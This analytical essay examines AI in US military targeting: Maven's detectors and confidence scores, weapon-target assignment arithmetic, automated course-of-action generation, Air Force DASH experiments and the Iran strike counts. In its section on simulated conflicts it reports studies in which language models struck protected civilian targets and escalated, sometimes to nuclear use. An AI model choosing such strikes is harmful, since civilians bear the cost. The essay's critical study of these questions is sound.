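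Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, is more optimistic about the technology in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). She accepts that the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s was unreliable in new weather, light and terrain. But she argues that computer vision is now mature, that newer general-purpose models need fewer labelled examples, and that the main obstacles are institutional. For instance, secrecy rules keep developers from the images they need, and approval procedures prevent updates to a model while the enemy's equipment changes.

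Manson reports that the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and that officials were later able to show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that there had been many problems and that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

Some of this disagreement is about the task, because a model can be ready for monitoring and tracking but unfit for targeting. Pierson's strongest examples are spotting changes across wide areas and following ships or vehicles over time, for which a rough label is often enough. She notes that targeting requires finer distinctions, such as between a T-72 tank and a T-90, and that the labels for those are hard to obtain and go out of date.

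### Why confidence scores mislead

Ignoring boxes with low scores screens out bad detections only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scored at 90 percent are correctly labeled.

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model reported 90 percent confidence but was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions. A staff relying on that confidence figure would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 detections and made about 75. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the model was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

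Part of the reason is that many classifiers divide a total of 100 percent among the labels they have, even when none of them is right. If those labels are "launcher", "truck" and "bus", a combine harvester may score highly as a "launcher" only because the other two labels fit even worse.

Even when a model works as designed, its confidence scores can mislead if the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrate it on a collection of images in which half the vehicles are launchers. In the survey of 10,000 vehicles, where only one in a hundred is a launcher, a box marked 95 percent would be right only about 15 percent of the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real share of launchers, but in wartime the staff is often still trying to find that out. Pierson writes that there is little doctrine on how analysts should handle confidence scores.

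### Why missed objects are harder to notice

Precision, the share of flagged objects that are real launchers, is fairly easy to measure because analysts need to check only what the software flagged. Measuring the hit rate, the share of real launchers that the software finds, also requires knowing how many launchers were present, because nothing on the screen marks the ones it missed. The organisers of an exercise know that number because they placed the vehicles, but in a war the searching side does not.

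Analysts could estimate how many launchers the software missed by checking a random sample of the vehicles it left unflagged, but this takes a lot of work. After the first detector has gone through the 10,000 vehicles, 9,415 are unflagged, and 10 of those are launchers. An analyst who examined 1,000 of the unflagged vehicles would find about one launcher, which is too few for a reliable estimate, and would be strongly tempted to stop looking.

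Analysts can also estimate the total by comparing what two sensors find, a method ecologists use to count animals. If each sensor finds 90 launchers and they have 81 in common, the estimated total is 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100. This again requires the sensors' errors to be independent. If another 30 launchers are under roofs that hide them from both sensors, the true total is 130, but the formula still gives 100.

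A model can keep missing the same kinds of objects after retraining if its new training images come mainly from boxes that analysts have confirmed or rejected. The model drew those boxes around things it already detects, so it gets little training on what it misses.

### The case for imperfect detectors

Supporters of these systems reply that comparing people and software on the same images is unfair to the software, because much imagery is never seen by a person and analysts can miss things in what they do watch. Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot, and says that in Afghanistan the software began to detect people the screeners had not seen. Computer vision helped analysts get through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. In Semafor's *Humans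 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials said that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the changes in satellite images that people missed at Minab.

If the 2024 figures are hit rates, they show how strong the argument can be. Suppose 100 launchers are spread evenly across a region, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the imagery. At 84 percent, they would find about eight launchers, while software that examines all the imagery at 60 percent would find 60. The analysts would have to examine more than 71 percent of the imagery to find more launchers than the software.

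But good analysts do not search at random. If the tenth they choose contains half the launchers, they find 42. That is fewer than the software's 60 but more than the 30 or so it would find in bad weather. Machines therefore have the greatest advantage when analysts have little idea where to look and the conditions resemble the training images.

Wider searches also bring in more false alarms. Suppose the first 10,000 vehicles were near known missile bases, and the force now adds 90,000 from the rest of the country, only 10 of which are launchers. A detector with a 90 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag nine of the launchers and about 4,500 other vehicles. At one minute per box, checking those would take 75 hours. If nobody has that time, the force must either raise the threshold and miss more launchers or check the boxes less thoroughly.

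Pierson proposes making machine detection the default and keeping people for interpretation, much as some radiologists let software check a scan first. The arithmetic supports this for wide searches, as long as people actually interpret the results, because detecting more vehicles does not establish who is in them.

During the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would have counted Maven's result as correct whether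 or not the survivor's account was true.

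## How does software turn the picture into recommended actions, and are they sound?

Once a staff has accepted a detection as real, software now also proposes what to do about it. If there are few enough options to list, it can score each one and recommend the best. Otherwise, it can draft candidate plans, called courses of action, for the commander to choose from. In both cases the advice depends heavily on values and assumptions that people entered beforehand.

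### Matching weapons to threats

One missile is heading for an airfield, which planners have valued at 10, and another is heading for a fuel store, which they have valued at 6. The defenders have two interceptors. Interceptor A has a 0.8 probability of stopping the missile heading for the airfield and a 0.7 probability of stopping the other. For interceptor B, an older type, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2.

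Operations researchers call this a weapon-target assignment problem. For each possible assignment, the software multiplies the value of each site by the chance that the missile aimed at it gets through, then adds the two results to get the expected loss. If A goes to the second missile and B to the first, the expected loss is 10 × 0.4 = 4 for the airfield and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for the fuel store, or 5.8 in total. If both interceptors go to the first missile, it has only an 8 percent chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.4, assuming the misses are independent), but no interceptor protects the fuel store.

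| Assignment | Expected loss if the fuel store is worth 6 | Expected loss if it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A to first missile, B to second | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| A to second missile, B to first | **5.8** | 5.2 |
| Both to first missile | 6.8 | **4.8** |
| Both to second missile | 11.4 | 11.0 |

It is better to use B against the first missile and A to protect the fuel store, because B is nearly useless against the second missile. Many people would instead use A, the better interceptor, to defend the more valuable site, which raises the expected loss to 6.8.

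If planners value the fuel store at 4, the best choice is to fire both interceptors at the first missile and leave the store undefended. At a value of about 4.6, the recommendation changes, even though the missiles and interceptors are the same. A crew with seconds to act would see the new recommendation but probably not the value behind it. If somebody set that value in peacetime, when the store was half empty, the software can give bad advice even if its calculation is correct.

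The best assignment depends on the probabilities as much as on the values. With the fuel store's value back at 6, the best assignment changes if B's chance of stopping the first missile drops from 0.6 to below 0.5. An estimate of 0.6 from trials in clear weather could easily be that far off at night in bad weather.

Expected loss is also an average, and some commanders have good reason not to minimize it. The recommended assignment leaves a 40 percent chance of losing the airfield, twice the risk of the more obvious choice. A commander who cannot keep fighting without the airfield should give it a higher value. If the airfield's value were 15, for example, the software would send both interceptors to defend it.

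Two interceptors and two missiles allow only four assignments, which a person could compare on paper. With ten of each, there are ten billion, which is why crews want software. The example also assumes that no third missile is coming. To decide whether to hold an interceptor back, the software would need an intelligence judgement about what the enemy will fire next.

For attacks, the Maven Smart System's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets, according to CSIS. Public demonstrations show users comparing these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A computer can measure all three, but people have to judge how much the target is worth and how much harm to civilians would be acceptable.

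### Generating courses of action

The brigade on the river has a harder problem than the interceptor crew, because nobody has given it a list of places to put its reserve battalion. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how software could produce such a list and choose from it, in stages that follow army doctrine. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. The paper does not test the design, but the design is a useful guide to how a planning system might work, because armed forces disclose so little about their own.

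A language model first extracts the assigned tasks, their purpose and any constraints from the order issued by higher headquarters. It then infers tasks that the order leaves unstated. For example, an order to hold the south bank implies watching the stretch between the bridges. Park and colleagues want the greatest precision at this stage because a mistake about the mission will carry into every plan that follows.

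Next, the software maps the enemy. It combines layers showing terrain, roads and weather with a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges its forces. For example, the template may place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. The software corrects the template with reported sightings, and a generative model estimates where unseen units are likely to be. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. If another headquarters copies the map without the dashes, its staff may mistake an estimated artillery battery for an observed one.

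The software then lists what the enemy might do and ranks the possibilities by likelihood and threat. It generates plans for its own side and runs each one in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely plan. It compares the plans by chance of success, expected losses and the reliability of the estimates, then recommends one and shows where its advantages arise. The commander makes the decision. Park and colleagues prefer separate models for different stages because the staff can then trace a bad recommendation to its cause.

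Testing plans only against the enemy's most likely move could lead the brigade to choose the wrong one. Suppose the software estimates a 45 percent chance that the enemy will cross at the eastern bridge, 35 percent at the western bridge and 20 percent at the bend between them. A reserve at the eastern bridge would stop a crossing there 90 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time at the western bridge and 10 percent at the bend. A reserve in the middle would succeed 65 percent of the time at the eastern bridge, 60 percent at the western bridge and 70 percent at the bend. The eastern position is better against the most likely attack, but over all three possible attacks it succeeds 53 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the central position.

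Those percentages for the enemy's choices come partly from the doctrinal template. If the template shows this enemy always crossing at bridges, the software may give the bend a tiny probability or leave it out, and then it won't recommend guarding the bend, however many simulations it runs.

Park and colleagues also suggest training the simulation on the plans identified as best from tactical discussion, doctrine and past battles. This would give an inexperienced staff access to a lot of accumulated judgement. But a plan's score would then partly measure how closely it resembles what experts already favour, and an enemy who has read the same doctrine can anticipate such plans.

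They write that current AI can produce all the possible options when given data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. US Air Force experiments support them on the number of options, but the results on the quality of those options are harder to interpret.

### What the Air Force experiments found

In April 2025, the Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each of the first three dealt with one step in a battle manager's work. The first tested a function called "perceive actionable entity" (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*). In practice, this means recommending what a force could do about a target.

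DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without software, built tools to help them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). It was about as accurate as they were.

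Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the series, gave more modest numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. The machine was therefore 120 times as fast but produced only about three times as many options, so he and the official account were probably counting different things. He added that not all of the machine's options were workable. For example, it proposed infrared-guided weapons when cloud would have blocked their view of the target.

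Software can generate more options than an officer has time to read. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, about three times as long as the operators took to devise their own. The software therefore has to rank the options, and the officer may look at only the first few. Some recommendations are also invalid, but developers can sometimes fix the errors quickly. The Department of War reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

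The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British operators took part. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. The software tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The Air Force did not publish the figures for the other tools.

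The comparison probably exaggerates the AI tools' advantage. The scenarios mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave these details in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

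Weather is another reason for caution. It caused the error Claude described in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully model it, so organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the tools could now keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

It also measures only whether a plan could work, so it would not show when a list of ten workable plans omits the one an experienced commander would have chosen. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. If she is right, a fair measure of time would include the minutes people spend on the remaining 20 percent.

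In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. Tools from different companies passed their results to one another through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice.

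Joining tools lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. The Air Force has not published what share of MASH's plans were workable. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund said data analysis was continuing and early trends showed faster decisions.

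The latest DASH, in July 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This should make them more realistic, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on what counts as a workable plan.

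### What language models add

Much of what reaches a headquarters is text, including orders, patrol reports, intelligence summaries and legal guidance. Staff can use language models to search this text with ordinary questions, summarise it and write first drafts of plans. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools of this kind in Maven. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with allies.

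A 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features shows how software might connect the battlefield picture to action. An analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and several proposed courses of action, and uses the same screen to start carrying out parts of the one chosen.

Plain-language questions help an officer who has never learned to write database queries, but the answers can cover only what the system holds. If the officer asks whether any civilians live near the fuel depot and the database has no record of them, the assistant should reply that it found no records. It should not reply that there are no civilians, because missing records don't establish that nobody lives there.

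Language models can also look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections over time, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That could reveal a supply route that no single image shows. It could also mislead, because most detections from a detector with the 15 percent precision calculated earlier would be false alarms, which can also form patterns. For example, if the detector mistook a dairy's tanker lorries for missile launchers, their regular delivery route would appear in the data as a pattern of launcher movements.

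### How a summary can lose the important part

A patrol near the river reports twelve trucks heading for the bend with long loads under tarpaulins. It says the loads may be pontoon sections, but the only witness saw them at dusk from 800 metres, and there is a timber yard on the same road. A language model limited to a one-sentence summary writes that twelve trucks carrying pontoon sections are moving towards the bend. A second summary, based on the first, reports an enemy bridging column.

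The first summary kept the number of trucks, the direction and the most important possibility. It dropped the word "may", the viewing conditions and the timber yard, which are short details but determine how far the commander should trust the rest. The summary could still score well on a test that counted how many of the report's facts it kept.

Leaving out a qualification differs from hallucination, in which a model makes up something with no basis in its sources. The organisers of DASH 3 watched for hallucinations and saw none. Giving a model a fixed set of checked documents, as they did, is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations, but the model could still leave out a qualification. A reviewer who looked only for invented facts could miss the omission, because the trucks, the bend and the pontoons are all in the patrol's report.

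Dates are especially easy to lose. A summary can turn "in military use when last checked in March" into "military fuel depot".

Human staff officers make the same mistake, and tired ones probably make it often. Language models make the problem larger because they can summarise everything. If a brigade receives 500 reports a day and the model drops an important qualification from 2 percent of them, the staff gets ten misleading summaries a day, with no indication of which ones. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the source, date and degree of certainty in separate fields that the model cannot rewrite. They can also link each sentence of a summary to the passage behind it, though this helps only if somebody has time to open the link.

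### Which models Maven uses

Maven's language tools originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon replaced it in 2026 after a dispute with the company over limits on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael represents one side of the dispute, and he gave no measurements.

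In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build each application choose its model, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar was describing the whole department, so only the OpenAI and xAI models are publicly tied to Maven by name.

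This arrangement keeps the Pentagon from depending on one company. It also means two Maven applications may give different advice from the same data, and an application's behaviour may change when its builder switches models.

### How models behave in simulated conflicts

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how much language models differ when they choose targets. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use sites such as a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. He ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

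He also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a harm score based on the deaths in three comparable historical attacks. The scores ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average harm score, turns 1–4 | Average harm score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
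| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

LLaMA, GPT-4o and Gemini all sometimes attacked targets that the laws of war protect. LLaMA did so in significantly more simulations than the other two, while the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The setting did not significantly affect strikes on civilian targets. Every model's harm scores rose during the simulations, which matters for planning tools that repeatedly revise their advice as a battle develops.

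The models still avoided civilian targets most of the time. Six countries each taking three actions in each of 14 turns would make 252 choices, and choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. LLaMA averaged fewer than four. But a tool that proposes bombing a hospital in one choice out of a hundred is dangerous for a commander to use, especially if it makes hundreds of proposals a day.

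These results do not predict how Maven would behave. Drinkall notes that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The models were general-purpose versions without military training, and they acted as governments, whereas a staff tool advises an officer within rules set by others. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 also date from 2024. His finding that models differ is more likely to last than his ranking of these three. He concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable results for the models it now uses.

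Drinkall adapted his simulation from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which looked at escalation in general rather than the choice of targets. All five models in that study showed some tendency to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons in the simulation. In 2026 Kenneth Payne had newer models play the leaders of opposing countries in nuclear crises. Park and colleagues take his results as evidence that models can now reason strategically and may be useful in wargames. But a model that reasons well about a crisis can still make it worse, so its restraint has to be tested separately.

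Fewer studies compare language models with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on some individual actions. A planning tool could therefore seem sensible to officers in most exercises and still, in a real crisis, recommend an action that few of them would have considered.

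## How much faster do operations become, and does speed win?

The most quoted figure for how much AI speeds up a military staff comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. In her study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco wrote that the corps could "match the performance" of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

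Probasco does not define "match", which could mean that the two cells handled the same number of targets a day, spent the same time on each one, or chose the right targets equally often. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023, but the study gives no performance data.

The 2003 cell was also fighting an enemy who moved and hid, while the exercises started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The head counts may not cover the same jobs either. Probasco's team saw company engineers working beside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies had contributed to the system. If the 2,000 included everyone who supplied the cell with intelligence and the 20 were only the people at the screens, much of the difference comes from who was counted. Two decades of ordinary progress in computers and satellites account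 for some of the rest.

The claim has become more definite as others have repeated it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes 20 soldiers handling a "targeting workload" equal to that of 2,000, although Probasco never mentions workload. The corps plausibly saved a lot of labour, but the hundredfold figure is much less reliable.

Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the whole cell, or one every 72 seconds for each of 20 people working separately. The army does not appear to have announced that any unit has reached the goal.

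### What the strike counts in Iran measure

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March 2026 (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 after 38 days. US Central Command released other totals in between, reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, an Israel National News report and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

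| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Approximate daily rate since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 450 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 280 |

The drop on the second day is approximate, because these totals are rounded and some strikes may have been counted late. But the software was available on both days, and one would expect a force that began with a finished target list to strike quickly at first and then slow down. Caine called the opening attack "the culmination of months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning", and said that hundreds of the targets were "pre-planned".

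A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to decide that quickly, because target files can be prepared in advance. If 100 analysts each complete one file a day, they have 1,000 after ten days. The force can then strike all 1,000 targets in a day, whether each file took eight minutes or eight hours.

The dynamic targets would be a better test of speed. There were about 4,000 of them, or 105 a day, and Caine said forces "immediately addressed" them, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. The Pentagon has not published how long those strikes took from detection to impact. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* puts the time for a single targeting cell at minutes, down from hours before Maven, but gives no typical figure. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, already wanted to destroy newly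 found targets within "single-digit minutes".

The largest claims are about capacity. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven, and cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who credited language models with a further fivefold gain. GZERO Media (2026) reports Katrina Manson's figures as 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. At 5,000 a day, the military could have processed all 13,000 targets in under three days. It struck about 340 a day, or 7 percent of that capacity. Either the 5,000 includes many objects that were not ready to strike, or something other than software limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting.

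### Where the time goes

Drew Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data, which allows a rough estimate of how much time software could save. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, with 97 spent assembling data and three spent thinking about it.

| Speed of assembly | Assembly time | Total time | Overall gain | Share spent on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 97 minutes | 100 minutes | None | 3% |
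| 10 times faster | 9.7 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 7.9 times | 24% |
| 100 times faster | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 25 times | 76% |
| Instant | 0 | 3 minutes | 33 times | 100% |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The part of a job that does not get faster limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Making assembly ten times faster makes the whole job about eight times faster. Even instant assembly would make it only about 33 times faster, because the three minutes of thinking remain.

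The tenfold and fivefold gains claimed for Maven would multiply to fifty, which is more than 33. To work fifty times faster, the analysts would have to finish the whole job in two minutes, less than they used to spend on thinking alone. Cukor's proportions may be wrong, or the larger number of targets may partly reflect more people working at once. The analysts may also now spend less time thinking about each target, but a count of targets cannot show whether they do.

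Three minutes of thought per target may also have been too little. If assembly became instant, analysts could spend ten minutes thinking about each target and still finish ten times faster than before.

Staff work is only part of a kill chain. Suppose it takes an hour, and a cruise missile then takes 40 minutes to fly 600 kilometres at 900 km/h. If the staff work becomes eight times faster, the total falls from 100 minutes to about 48, so the whole process is only about twice as fast.

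The value of saving those 52 minutes depends on the target. In the river example, the pontoon column will reach the bend in forty minutes, so a staff that needs an hour to decide will miss it, while one that needs eight minutes may not. The fuel depot will still be there next week, so deciding faster gains little unless the depot is about to supply an attack.

### The case for tempo

Much of the theory behind tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and military theorist. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. A side that completes the loop faster can change the situation again before its opponent has responded to the last change.

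Suppose the brigade on the river completes a loop in thirty minutes and the enemy takes two hours. By the time the enemy's order to cross at the bend reaches its engineers, the brigade has had time for four loops. It may have moved its reserve to the bend, shelled the approach road and begun to threaten the enemy's flank. The enemy is then following a plan for a situation that no longer exists. Boyd expected repeated surprises like this to leave an opponent confused and unable to act as one force, which could matter more than the damage from any single attack.

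Tempo is relative, so if both sides become ten times faster, neither gains an advantage. A force can also gain an advantage by slowing its opponent. Caine said that US cyber and space forces moved first against Iran, "blinding" its ability to see, communicate and respond.

The Pentagon calls the aim "decision advantage", a term Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg used in his March 2026 memo on Maven. According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His deputy director of operations, Brigadier General John Cogbill, went further, saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good", according to Hvylya. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) that AI made the Iran campaign substantially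 more productive. He calls targeting "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process".

Missile launchers are probably their best example. A launcher that fires two missiles a day will fire ten fewer if the attacker destroys it on the first day instead of the sixth, so the same strike is worth more early. Data in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) show Iranian missile and drone launches falling sharply during those hours. According to Central Command, launch rates were down by over 90 percent by 25 March.

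The timing fits the argument that speed helps, but the launch data are not enough to separate the effect of faster decisions from other possible causes. The attack came as a surprise, planners had spent years choosing the targets, and Israel flew hundreds of sorties of its own. Iran may also have held missiles back for a longer war.

### How a Chinese military newspaper reads Maven

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for a stage of war in which AI is used throughout sensing, planning and weapons. In their scheme, this stage follows mechanised warfare and warfare built on information networks. In October 2026, two contributors to the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, applied these ideas to Maven in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation").

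Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin credit Maven with rapidly screening more than a thousand key targets in Iran, coordinating the weapons of several services and cutting the kill chain to minutes. They say it has grown from an experimental algorithm into permanent infrastructure for US command.

They also list weaknesses, including jamming, camouflage and the danger of storing so much secret data together. Another is that during intense operations Maven may produce more information than commanders can absorb, which could make their decisions worse or slower even if the system itself works faster.

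Zhang and Li appear to rely on foreign media for Maven's combat record, so their agreement with American officials about its speed is not independent confirmation. One newspaper article cannot establish what Chinese war planners believe, but it does suggest that readers in the Chinese armed forces are learning to see Maven both as a model and as something to attack.

### Why faster predictions may need more judgement

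In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) question the common claim that replacing people with AI will speed up combat. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly correspond to the four steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a truck is carrying pontoons. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth, such as how much risk to a village is acceptable to stop the truck.

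Their argument comes from economics. When bread becomes cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Similarly, when machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, an organisation makes more of them, and someone has to decide what to do about each one. Good data and good judgement then become more valuable because the organisation is short of them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to help most with tasks that have plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics and administration. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so they expect people and software to share that work. They think automation is most dangerous when the goal is clear but the data is poor. For example, a machine ordered to destroy launchers will efficiently attack the wrong targets if it has bad information about where the launchers are.

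Military history partly supports them. Machines took over much of the physical work of war in the industrial era, and digital networks later took over much of the work of collecting and sending information. In both cases the strain moved to another part of the loop, and headquarters grew to cope with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that war may lack the good data and clear judgement that businesses rely on.

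Scarlet Dragon's targeting cell shrank to 20 people, which looks like a counterexample to Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. They could reply that the work had moved elsewhere. The number of Maven users did double during the war with Iran, but many of them were probably doing the same jobs before with other software, so the increase does not show whether the work moved.

A better objection is that they wrote before language models could draft whole plans. The tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments did some of the planning they had expected people to keep. But someone still has to decide what the plan should protect, just as someone had to set the value of the fuel store in the interceptor example.

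### Who gets to decide

Faster systems also change who makes the decisions. According to Goldfarb and Lindsay, if commanders can specify in advance exactly when the force should act, machines can apply that one judgement thousands of times, which shifts authority towards senior commanders. Where the right choice depends on local details, junior officers must make more of the decisions, and they need to understand both the politics and the software.

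A shared map makes central control tempting in either case, because a general hundreds of kilometres away can watch a company's fight. Suppose the brigade's software helps analysts find 20 possible targets an hour, but the division's general insists on approving each one. At five minutes apiece, the general gets through 12 an hour. After twelve hours, 96 targets are waiting, and the newest will not reach the front of the queue for eight hours. If the analysts found targets faster, the queue would grow faster too.

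The obvious remedy is to delegate. The same map can help, since a company commander who sees the whole plan has less need to ask for instructions. Delegation can also speed up a campaign without new software. Hegseth said US forces were attacking Iran with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". Some of the pace that officials attribute to AI may therefore come from looser rules.

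### Weapons and supplies

Cooper said that more than 2,000 munitions had been used against nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, or at least one per target on average. The average may be far higher, because Caine had already cited "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance after 57 hours, but the two officers may have been counting different things.

Even at the lower figure of 340 targets a day, a force with 10,000 suitable weapons that uses one per target runs out in about 29 days. If better software lets it strike 1,000 a day, it runs out in ten. The faster pace may be worthwhile if it ends the war within those ten days, but not if the enemy can wait until the weapons are gone.

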